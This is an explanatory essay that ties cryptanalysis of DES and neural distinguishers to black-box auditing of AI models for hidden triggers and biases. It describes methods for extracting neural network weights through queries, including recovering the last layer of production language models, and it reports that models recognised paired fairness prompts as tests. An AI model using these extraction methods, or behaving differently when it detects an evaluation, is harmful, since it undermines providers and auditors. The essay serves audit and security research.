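Suppose the attacker has N known plaintexts. Without any bias, the relation would hold for about N/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √N/2. A bias of ε shifts the expected count by Nε, which is 2ε√N standard deviations. If the bias halves, the attacker needs four times as many plaintexts to get the same shift in standard deviations. The data needed therefore grow as 1/ε², compared with 1/p for a differential.

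For the three combined relations, 1/ε² is 256. With 256 plaintexts, the attacker expects a count of 144 or 112, depending on the key, with a standard deviation of about 8. By Matsui's formula, the attacker guesses the key information correctly 97.7 per cent of the time. The formula gives 84.1 per cent with 64 plaintexts and 99.8 per cent with 512, so the number of plaintexts needed is 1/ε² multiplied by a constant that depends on how sure the attacker wants to be.

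### Matsui's attacks on DES

The most biased S-box relation in DES links one input bit to the XOR of all four output bits. The two agree for only 12 of the 64 inputs, a bias of −20/64. To cover five rounds, Matsui used this relation twice, along with two uses of another whose bias is −10/64. The lemma gives

ε = 8 × (10/64)² × (20/64)² ≈ 0.019

so about 2,800 known plaintexts are enough for a 97.7 per cent success rate. That is just within the budget of the auditor with three thousand queries, though it yields only the XOR of several key bits.

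Matsui left the last round out of the relation to recover more of the key. The attacker guesses the last-round key bits that affect the relation, uses each guess to undo part of that round, and counts how often the relation holds. A wrong guess mostly destroys the bias, so the guess whose count is furthest from half the total is probably right. For eight rounds of DES, only six bits of the last-round key affect the relation, so there are 64 candidates.

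Choosing among 64 candidates takes more data than deciding a single bit. Matsui calculated a success rate of 78.5 per cent with 4/ε² plaintexts and 96.7 per cent with 8/ε². The rates in his experiments were higher, at 88 and 99 per cent. Baignères and colleagues later estimated that the data needed to find k key bits this way grow in proportion to k, so adding one key bit doubles the number of candidates but requires only a little more data.

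Matsui's program broke eight-round DES in 40 seconds on a workstation, using 2²¹ (about two million) known plaintexts. Breaking twelve rounds took 2³³ known plaintexts and 50 hours. He calculated that an attacker would need about 2⁴⁷ for the full sixteen rounds. Biham and Shamir's differential attack also needs 2⁴⁷ plaintexts, but the attacker has to choose them.

In 1994 Matsui reduced the number of known plaintexts needed to break DES to 2⁴³, partly by ranking the candidate keys and trying the most likely first. He also carried out the attack on twelve computers and found all 56 key bits in fifty days. Generating the plaintexts and ciphertexts took forty of those days, and searching for the key took ten.

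Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to know the plaintexts. In ASCII text, one bit of every character is always 0, so an attacker can test a relation on ciphertexts alone if its only plaintext bit is one of these. Bits that take one value more often than the other also help, although they weaken the bias. Matsui estimated that 2²⁹ ciphertexts would break eight-round DES if the plaintexts were English sentences in ASCII. The same regularity had been an obstacle to Biham and Shamir.

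### An attack as a choice between two distributions

Baignères and colleagues treat linear attacks and many related attacks as the same statistical problem. A source produces independent samples from one of two distributions, D₀ for the cipher or D₁ for the ideal. A distinguisher takes n samples and outputs "D₀" or "D₁". Its advantage, the same measure that Huang and colleagues use in their audit game, equals 1 − 2Pₑ, where Pₑ is the average of the two error rates.

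If both distributions are known, the best possible distinguisher uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed samples under D₀ divided by their probability under D₁. It answers "D₀" if the ratio is at least 1. No other distinguisher has a greater advantage with the same number of samples, however much computing power it uses. In practice, one takes logarithms and adds up a score for each sample:

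score of outcome z = log(Pr₀[z] / Pr₁[z])

Suppose one source of random bits produces 1 with probability 9/16 and another with probability 1/2. Using natural logarithms, each 1 adds about 0.118 to the score and each 0 subtracts about 0.134. After 256 bits, a positive total, which requires at least 137 ones, points to the biased source. This distinguisher is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, so its advantage is about 0.68. Reducing the error to 2.3 per cent takes 1,024 bits. The linear attack needed only 256 bits for that error rate because it distinguished between biases of +1/16 and −1/16, which are twice as far apart as 1/16 and 0.

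For two distributions that are close together, Baignères and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is approximately

n = d / Σ (ε_z² / p_z)

where p_z is the probability of outcome z under D₁, ε_z is the amount by which its probability under D₀ differs, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The constant d depends on the error rate one will accept. With two equally likely outcomes under D₁, the sum is 4ε², so Matsui's 1/ε² rule is a special case.

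An attacker may know the ideal distribution but not how the cipher departs from it. Baignères and colleagues recommend a chi-squared test for this case. For each outcome, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. It needs only a constant factor more samples than the likelihood ratio test. They cite an earlier chi-squared attack on DES by Vaudenay, which was slightly weaker than linear cryptanalysis but didn't require knowing exactly what happens inside the cipher. An auditor who has a reference model but no theory of the hidden behaviour also knows only one of the two distributions.

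An attacker doesn't have to fix the number of samples in advance either. Junod's *On the Optimality of Linear, Differential, and Sequential Distinguishers* formalizes distinguishers that examine samples one at a time and can stop once the evidence is strong enough.

### Choosing what to measure

These tests count how often each outcome occurs. A 128-bit block has 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, which is too many to count, so the attacker has to reduce each output to a value with far fewer possibilities. Linear cryptanalysis reduces it to the XOR of a few bits. Baignères and colleagues prove that if no such XOR has much bias, the cipher also has some protection against attacks that examine several XORs together. This protection doesn't extend to every measurement.

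They illustrate this with an artificial source. It produces a long list of numbers from 0 to 3, all random except the last. To get the last number, the source adds up the others, adds 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 4. If the list has 64 numbers, even the best XOR of bits has a bias of only 2⁻³³, and an attacker who uses it would need around 2⁶⁴ lists. But an attacker can instead subtract the other numbers from the last and take the remainder after dividing by 4, which for this source is always 0 or 1. For random numbers, it would be 0 or 1 only half the time, so ten lists would all give 0 or 1 by chance about once in a thousand tries.

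A failed test therefore means only that one measurement detected nothing with the samples available. The source in this example is very easy to distinguish, but only if the tester thinks to subtract.

### Letting a neural network choose

In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Aron Gohr (2019) trained a neural network to find useful measurements by itself. The work concerns Speck32/64, a cipher from the US National Security Agency with a 32-bit block, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues (2021) describe the set-up and investigate what the network had learned.

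Gohr trained the network on ten million labelled pairs of ciphertexts, half from plaintexts with one particular difference and half from random plaintexts. The network then classified new pairs as one kind or the other. Gohr compared it with a conventional distinguisher, which looked up the difference between each pair of ciphertexts in a table of calculated probabilities. Benamira and colleagues later added a third distinguisher, which used no machine learning.

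| Rounds of Speck | Gohr's network | Difference table | Benamira and colleagues' distinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% | – |

These accuracies are for single pairs, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so at eight rounds the network barely beats guessing. But if many pairs came from the same source, then by the 1/bias² rule, combining about 5,000 independent classifications should identify the source 97.7 per cent of the time. Gohr also used a neural distinguisher to recover keys from eleven-round Speck, in an estimated time of 2³⁸, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack.

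The network had to be using more than the difference between the two ciphertexts, because the table already contained all the information in the difference. Gohr confirmed this by XORing both ciphertexts in a pair with the same random value, which leaves their difference unchanged. At five rounds, the network could tell altered pairs from unaltered ones 70.7 per cent of the time without retraining.

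Benamira and colleagues partly decrypted the pairs that the network had confidently classified as real. They found strong patterns in the differences one and two rounds before the end. Their own distinguisher uses these patterns directly by trying every relevant value of the last round's key bits, undoing that round, looking up the resulting differences in a table and averaging the probabilities. At five rounds, it classified 97.6 per cent of pairs the same way as the network, which is good evidence that the two rely on much the same information.

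Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023) identified the extra information more exactly in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*. The last round of Speck adds two numbers, and anyone with the ciphertext can work out one of them. The chance that a particular difference survives the addition depends on that number because of how digits carry. A difference table averages over all the number's possible values. Bao and colleagues improved the table-based distinguisher by adding explicit rules that take the number into account. Adding the same rules to the network didn't help, which suggests it had already learned them or something equivalent. They also cite a result for Simon, a related cipher without this kind of addition, where a network could match the difference table using the difference alone.

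The network's advantage on Speck thus seems to have come from familiar kinds of structure that the conventional distinguisher had ignored, but Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) still called the specific features unclear. In a review in *SoK*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues reported that 178 works had cited Gohr's paper by May 2024, and they found severe methodological problems in some of the peer-reviewed ones.

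### What a distinguisher proves

A successful distinguisher shows, with some known chance of error, that the source is not the ideal one, but it doesn't show why. Benamira and colleagues complain that Gohr's network, on its own, gave cryptanalysts little information about what was wrong with Speck. Finding the reason took separate work, with access to the cipher's design and the ability to decrypt the test pairs.

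In another example of that work, *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) describes training a network to distinguish a seven-round version of the cipher SKINNY, then changing the input bits to see which ones affected the network's output. This led to an explicit distinguisher that works for every key and that a person can check without the network.

A distinguisher also does not show that the deviation matters. Even a perfect block cipher is distinguishable from a random function. A random function with 64-bit outputs would probably repeat an output within 2³³ distinct queries, while the cipher never does. This difference exists only because ciphertexts must be decryptable.

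Linear cryptanalysis exposed a flaw in DES, and Matsui used it to recover a key. Yet *A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES*, written about 25 years after the cipher's development, describes trying every key as the most realistic attack. The faster attacks needed too many plaintexts and ciphertexts, and DES became obsolete mainly because its key was short.

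## Recovering a neural network's weights from queries

Cryptanalysts have already used their methods to copy neural networks rather than audit them. In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a network and works out its weights from the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argued for using cryptanalysis this way in 2020, and cryptographers have been publishing such attacks since.

### A network as a keyed function

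A trained network combines an input with its weights to produce an output, much as a cipher combines a plaintext with a key. An attacker who picks the inputs is carrying out a kind of chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if networks withstood them by accident, since network designers aim for accuracy and don't consider these attacks. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini called this argument "proof by intuition".

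The 2020 paper also names three ways in which the problem differs from ordinary cryptanalysis. First, a cryptanalyst can succeed just by distinguishing a cipher from a random function, but in model extraction only recovering the actual weights is of interest. Second, networks tend to have large inputs and small outputs, such as an image in and a single number out, which makes them more like message authentication codes, which use a secret key to condense a message into a short tag, than like block ciphers. Third, and most important in practice, networks calculate with rounded real numbers, whereas ciphers work on exact bits.

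### What happens when a neuron switches on

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The 2020 attack works on networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a network with two inputs and one such neuron:

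f(x, y) = 3 × max(0, 2x + 5y − 4) + 1

If 2x + 5y is less than 4, the neuron is off and the output is 1. If it is more than 4, the neuron is on and the output rises in a straight line. In both regions, the second difference

f(x + h, y) + f(x − h, y) − 2f(x, y)

is zero for a small enough h. It isn't zero where the neuron switches on, for example at x = 2 and y = 0. With h = 0.1, the second difference there is 1.6 + 1 − 2 = 0.6, and dividing by h gives 6. This is 3 × 2, the neuron's outgoing weight times its weight for x. Varying y instead gives 15, or 3 × 5. The attacker now knows that the two input weights are in the ratio 2 to 5.

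These measurements don't separate the outgoing weight, 3, from the input weights, 2 and 5, but the attacker doesn't need the separate values. A neuron with input weights 4 and 10, bias −8 and outgoing weight 1.5 would produce the same outputs. Changing the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the outputs either. The attacker therefore aims to recover a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same outputs as the original.

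In a larger network, the attacker looks for inputs at which exactly one neuron is switching. The other neurons are fully on or fully off, so they add nothing to the second difference. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they know its effect and can attack the second layer in the same way, much as cryptanalysts strip off the rounds of a cipher one at a time. Carlini compares the method to a higher-order differential because it needs measurements on both sides of the switching point.

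*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) explains why small input changes are easier to exploit in neural networks than in ciphers. Even a one-bit difference soon spreads to many of a cipher's S-boxes, but a small enough change to a ReLU network's input leaves every neuron in the same state, so the output changes in exact proportion.

### Results with full outputs

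Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on networks of several sizes:

| Weights and biases | Hidden layers | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2 | 2¹⁶·⁰ (66,000) | 2⁻³⁸·⁰ |
| 1,110 | 3 | 2¹⁷·⁸ (230,000) | 2⁻²³·⁴ |
| 4,020 | 2 | 2¹⁸·⁵ (370,000) | 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ |
| 25,120 | 1 | 2¹⁹·² (600,000) | 2⁻²⁷·⁴ |
| 100,480 | 1 | 2²¹·⁵ (3 million) | 2⁻²⁴·⁷ |

The worst-case error is the largest gap between the outputs of the original and the copy. For the largest network, which recognized handwritten digits, it was about 4 parts in 100 million. That attack took less than an hour, but it used about three million queries, which is about thirty per parameter and a thousand times as many as the auditor's three thousand.

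The two largest networks have only one hidden layer, and the deeper ones have at most forty neurons in any layer. The attack was hard to scale up because a second difference doesn't show on which side of the switching point the neuron is active. In the example, max(0, 2x + 5y − 4) and max(0, 4 − 2x − 5y) bend at the same points and by the same amount. This leaves one unknown bit per neuron, its sign, and in general the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, as many as there are 256-bit AES keys.

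*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), avoids this search. One of the colleagues was Shamir, who also worked on the differential attack on DES. The attacker changes the input slightly, in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. The change carries through to the output only if that neuron is on. A single test can give the wrong answer, so the attacker repeats it at other inputs, and 200 were enough for most layers. The running time of the whole attack then grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each one.

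They tried this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment recovered only the signs, which had been the infeasible part, not the whole network.

Like the DES attack, these attacks depend on choosing the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that, for an attacker with only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits them is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method that always solves such a problem.

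### Seeing only the label

Many services return only a label, such as "dog", without the scores. The earlier researchers had regarded this as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare it to telling a cryptanalyst one property of a ciphertext instead of the ciphertext itself. They still extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on a single processor core.

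Attacks of this kind use the boundary between inputs with different labels, which an attacker can locate by adjusting an input until its label changes. The boundary is flat while every neuron stays in the same state and bends where a neuron switches. The attacker can study these bends instead of those in the output. But Chen and colleagues estimate that the work their attack requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

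A team that included Carlini and Shamir then presented a label-only attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Ito and colleagues doubt that the attack always runs in polynomial time. It needs to find inputs at which each neuron switches on or off, but in their trained networks some neurons stayed on, or stayed off, throughout a large number of queries. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it has no effect on the output, but leaving out one that is always on ruins the rest of the attack because it affects every later layer. In deeper networks, finding where some of these neurons switch can take exponentially many queries.

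Ito and colleagues get around this by working out the combined effect of such neurons from the next layer, where switches are easier to find. The copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as the stuck neurons stay stuck, which they do for nearly all inputs. This is good enough for copying an image classifier, but an auditor may care about the rare inputs on which the copy is wrong, since one of them could be the trigger.

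### Unknown designs and Transformers

In nearly all this work, the attacker knows the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers). Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this requirement for ReLU networks that return their raw output. Their attacker guesses the size of a layer, starting from one neuron, and runs part of the extraction. If the guess is five neurons too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in five zeros. Shen and colleagues believe theirs are the first full extractions of deep networks without knowledge of the architecture. The attacker still has to know the network's general type. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

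Language models are usually Transformers, which are harder to attack. A Transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The activation functions are often smooth, so an attacker has no sharp bend to look for.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses the curvature itself. A smooth function's second differences mix contributions from all the neurons, but an attacker can separate these contributions by taking many such differences. On small image-recognition Transformers, 8,193 queries were enough to recover the directions of the first layer's weights fairly accurately. Hasan and Vassilev then used more queries to fit the remaining weights and build replacement layers. Classifiers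 with these layers agreed with the originals on more than 92 per cent of images. But the attacker must feed numbers directly into a feed-forward network inside the model, which users of a chat service cannot do.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, published in December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered complete transformer blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters. At the largest size, the attack used less than half a query per parameter, partly because each query returned a list of 256 numbers. It also worked when the block calculated with only 16 bits, with an error below 1 per cent, which weakens the old objection that extraction needs 64-bit outputs. However, the blocks were synthetic, and the attacker knew their architecture and could submit arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a language model accepts only text.

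Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack on small Transformers with several layers. The attack requires the model to return its internal values at every position, calculated to very high precision.

### Part of a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives five reasons why the ReLU attacks don't scale to commercial language models. These models take words or pieces of words as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to an input. They use activation functions other than ReLU and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks of the time couldn't handle. They are also far larger than the networks those attacks had recovered, and their outputs are less precise.

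So the team used a different method, which recovers only the last layer. This layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, so the lists of scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. The number of lists at which this starts to happen is the model's width, meaning the length of its internal list. The same lists also yield the weights of the last layer, up to a linear transformation. On LLaMA 7B, the method gave a width of 4,096, plus or minus 2.

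Commercial services did not return full lists of scores, but some let users see the most likely next words and raise or lower the score of chosen words. The team combined these two features to reconstruct the lists. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

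The team told the affected companies in December 2023. According to the accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google restricted the use of the two features together after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. These restrictions made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users adjust the scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

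Carlini says this method has almost nothing in common with the ReLU attacks, and likens it to a known-plaintext attack because it needs only a large number of outputs. It works because only one linear step separates the internal numbers from the scores. According to the blog post, even a single non-linear step would stop it from working, so it probably can't be extended to the rest of the model. In the 2025 interview, Carlini knew of no way to make the ReLU approach work in more realistic conditions.

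Numerical outputs can still reveal smaller facts about a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to identify the number format of a model's scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

### What a copy would be worth to an auditor

Extracting a whole language model would effectively turn an auditor's black-box access into white-box access. The auditor could run the copy on their own computers, without a query budget, and inspect its weights.

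But an auditor who recovered the weights would still have to find the hidden behaviour. A cipher's key is useful at once, because the published design specifies how to use it. There is no such procedure for turning a model's weights into a list of its behaviours and their triggers.

An approximate copy of a model would take less work to make than an exact one, but relying on it in an audit would be riskier. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied attackers who measure a chip's power consumption while it runs a network, which goes beyond black-box access. In their simulations without noise, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten measurements, whereas recovering the weights of even a simple network could take more than 150,000. Far fewer were enough to make a copy that classified ordinary inputs about as accurately as the original. An auditor could test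 such a copy thoroughly and still miss hidden behavior in the original.

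## Experiments that change one part of a prompt

An auditor who cannot copy a model can still send it two prompts that differ in only one respect and compare the answers. This is behavioural auditing's closest counterpart to a differential in cryptanalysis. Suppose a model secretly steers users who mention York towards one company's products. It might recommend different banks to a user moving to York and a user moving to Leeds who ask otherwise identical questions. The auditor doesn't need to know which bank is best, just as a cryptanalyst can use the difference between two ciphertexts without being able to read either.

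### Tests that expect no change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software testing as a method called CheckList. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the output and counts how often the output changes. A directional test makes a change that should shift the output in one direction and counts how often the output shifts in the opposite direction.

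They tried both on commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is, using tweets about airlines:

| Change to the tweet | What counts as a failure | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different place, such as Canada for Cuba | The verdict changes | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| A different person's name | The verdict changes | 15.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| An added insult, such as "You are lame" | The rating becomes clearly more positive | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

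The tests only compare two outputs, so nobody had to label the tweets as positive or negative first. Classifiers like these normally give the same output for the same text, so one pair is enough to show an effect. One pair may not be enough for language models that write their answers partly at random, because their output can change even when the prompt doesn't.

### Swapping names

Labour economists have long tested for discrimination by sending employers pairs of identical résumés under different names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that White-sounding names received more calls back than Black-sounding ones. Researchers now do the same with language models. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. Across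 42 prompt templates, the advice was worse for names commonly associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. Adding a relevant number to the prompt could remove the difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, cite some audits that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants, although both kinds showed the model one application at a time. Their own audit used twelve applicant profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired each profile with forty names. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them or ranked them in groups of four. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant once Vohra and Ravikiran had corrected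 for the number of tests.

To find out what such an audit could miss, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10, so small biases may remain. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black-associated names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference was about half the size of the effect reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, and it was not statistically significant after correction.

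The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average. When the four candidates had the same profile under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked candidates equal when the profiles differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were concealing a racial preference. But when an open question asked what these requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. That fell to 2 per cent when the profiles also varied in quality. Putting both halves of a pair in the same prompt can evidently reveal that the prompt is a test.

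A name is also a less precise change than a flipped bit, because it may suggest class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on which signal of race the prompt used. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), leaving out one of 36 names reversed a comparison between applicants of different origins in 13 of 16 runs, though only where the difference was small to begin with.

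AI companies use paired prompts in their own evaluations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had treated them with equal care. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, since results can vary between runs.

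These pairs change more than one thing, because a good argument for a policy has different content from a good argument against it. A grader has to decide whether the two answers are equally good, which is harder than noticing that a verdict has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar evaluation. But model graders have weaknesses too, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates how rewording a grader's instructions can affect its judgements.

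### Separating an effect from chance

A model that answers the York question differently from the Leeds question might also answer the York question differently if asked it again. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) therefore compares sets of answers instead of single ones.

The auditor collects, say, ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program uses the embeddings to calculate how similar two answers are. The similarities among the 45 pairs of answers to the original prompt show how much answers vary without any edit. The auditor compares these with the similarities in the 100 pairs that combine an answer to the original prompt with an answer to the edited one. The difference between the two sets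 of similarities is the size of the edit's effect.

To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the twenty answers into two new groups of ten and recalculates the gap. This requires no further queries, so the auditor can repeat it many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a gap as large as the original one, the edit probably had an effect. This is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution.

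In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected four medical roles to make little difference and four non-medical roles, including a comedian and a child, to change the answers. Across GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, while five of the eight with non-medical roles were. The smaller Gemma 2 9B showed the reverse, with significant effects for three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones.

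The result also depended on how Rauba and colleagues measured similarity. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with their usual embedding model, but all four did with each of three alternatives. No role had a detectable effect in prompts of 800 tokens or more, so an auditor could overlook a trigger in a long document. Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence.

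*Don't Change My View* (2025) applies a similar test to ideological bias. It compares a model's answers under two system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation. The test shuffles answers only within the same question, so differences between questions don't affect the result.

### Harmless changes also change answers

Repeated sampling can also detect differences that no user would care about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two versions of the question that differed in little more than the dots after the initials. The model answered yes 87.0 per cent of the time to one version and 94.8 per cent to the other. With enough samples, a test of whether the two sets of answers are the same will always detect this difference.

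Their solution is to compare a new prompt with a set of wordings that the user considers equivalent. The test reports a difference only if the new prompt's rate of "yes" is far from the rate for every wording in the set. But with a fixed query budget, including more wordings means fewer samples of each. It also makes it more likely that one of them will resemble the new prompt by chance, which reduces the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. So far the method handles only yes-or-no answers.

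In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1 per cent of its answers. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 137 changed answers against 130, so the first result alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

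Editing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, which may itself affect the model's answer. Yang and colleagues therefore pair each edited prompt with a control, a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The shares need to match because larger edits have larger effects. On one triage question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

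With these controls, they reanalysed a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They tested four kinds of edit on 100 medical cases, with three questions about each case, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for exaggerated language in the smaller model. Repeated sampling alone would not have been a sufficient control, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the variation between repeated answers, but only 2 of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

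A control like this could be so strict that it hides real effects, especially if a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning. Yang and colleagues checked for this by changing the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers 87 and 96 per cent of the time, far more than after a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also found a real bias in how models guess occupations from biographies. Changing a man's biography to a woman's reduced the odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" over "nurse" by about 40 per cent, but it changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was much easier to detect from the answer probabilities, which many services do not provide.

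*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses the opposite kind of control, changing facts that should matter while keeping the wording and tone the same. In complaints about banks, for example, one edit multiplies every dollar amount by ten. If a model doesn't react to that edit, its failure to react to subtler changes means little. Lamerton and Roger use swapped politicians as a control in their work on models with planted behaviours.

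Recent measurements suggest that sensitivity to wording and format remains common:

- *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that format alone can move benchmark accuracy by tens of percentage points. It proposes reporting a model's best and worst accuracy over equivalent wordings, along with the usual figure.
- In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), one paraphrase of a sentiment task left only 0.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers in a form that a program could read. For three other versions of the task, the figure was between 94 and 99 per cent.
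- *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that the phrasing of multiple-choice answers still affected scores in four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that models may rely partly on surface patterns they learned in training.

These effects don't always distort a comparison. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares thirty answers to each original question with thirty to an altered version, for 26 models. The alterations didn't change accuracy on average. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found that rewording their instructions barely affected the difference between racial groups. Rewording had at first seemed to reverse that difference, but only because the groups had received different applications. When they compared comparable applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01.

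A cryptanalyst may need only one right pair, but if harmless edits change one answer in seven, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a single changed answer.

### An audit for inflated bills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make particularly good use of pairs in their audit, *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. Many providers charge by the token, so they earn more when a model writes longer answers. The audit tested five ways a provider could secretly make answers longer, such as adding a hidden instruction. Each made answers at least ten times as long on average, with little loss of accuracy overall.

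A user can't detect this from the answer's length without knowing how long it would normally be. But Chen and colleagues noticed that once one method was in place, strengthening it or adding another usually had much less effect. This is because the first method had already made the model very unlikely to stop writing.

The audit sends each question in two separate requests, once unchanged and once with a probe, a phrase that encourages a longer answer. The probe should lengthen an honest service's answer considerably, but should add little if the provider is already inflating answers. A question scores 2 points if the answer with the probe is no longer than the one without it, 1 if it is up to about 60 per cent longer, and 0 otherwise. The auditor asks 20 questions, which takes 40 queries, and adds up the three highest scores. A total of 3 or more raises an alarm, so at least two questions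 must score points.

Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on one collection of questions and tested the audit on another, using 20,000 simulated audits and four models they could run themselves. Because a provider might inflate only some answers, they varied the proportion of inflated answers from none to all and averaged the alarm rate. The average detection rate they report, 85.1 per cent, is therefore not the chance of catching a provider that inflates every answer. Results differed between models and methods, and one combination reached only 63.2 per cent.

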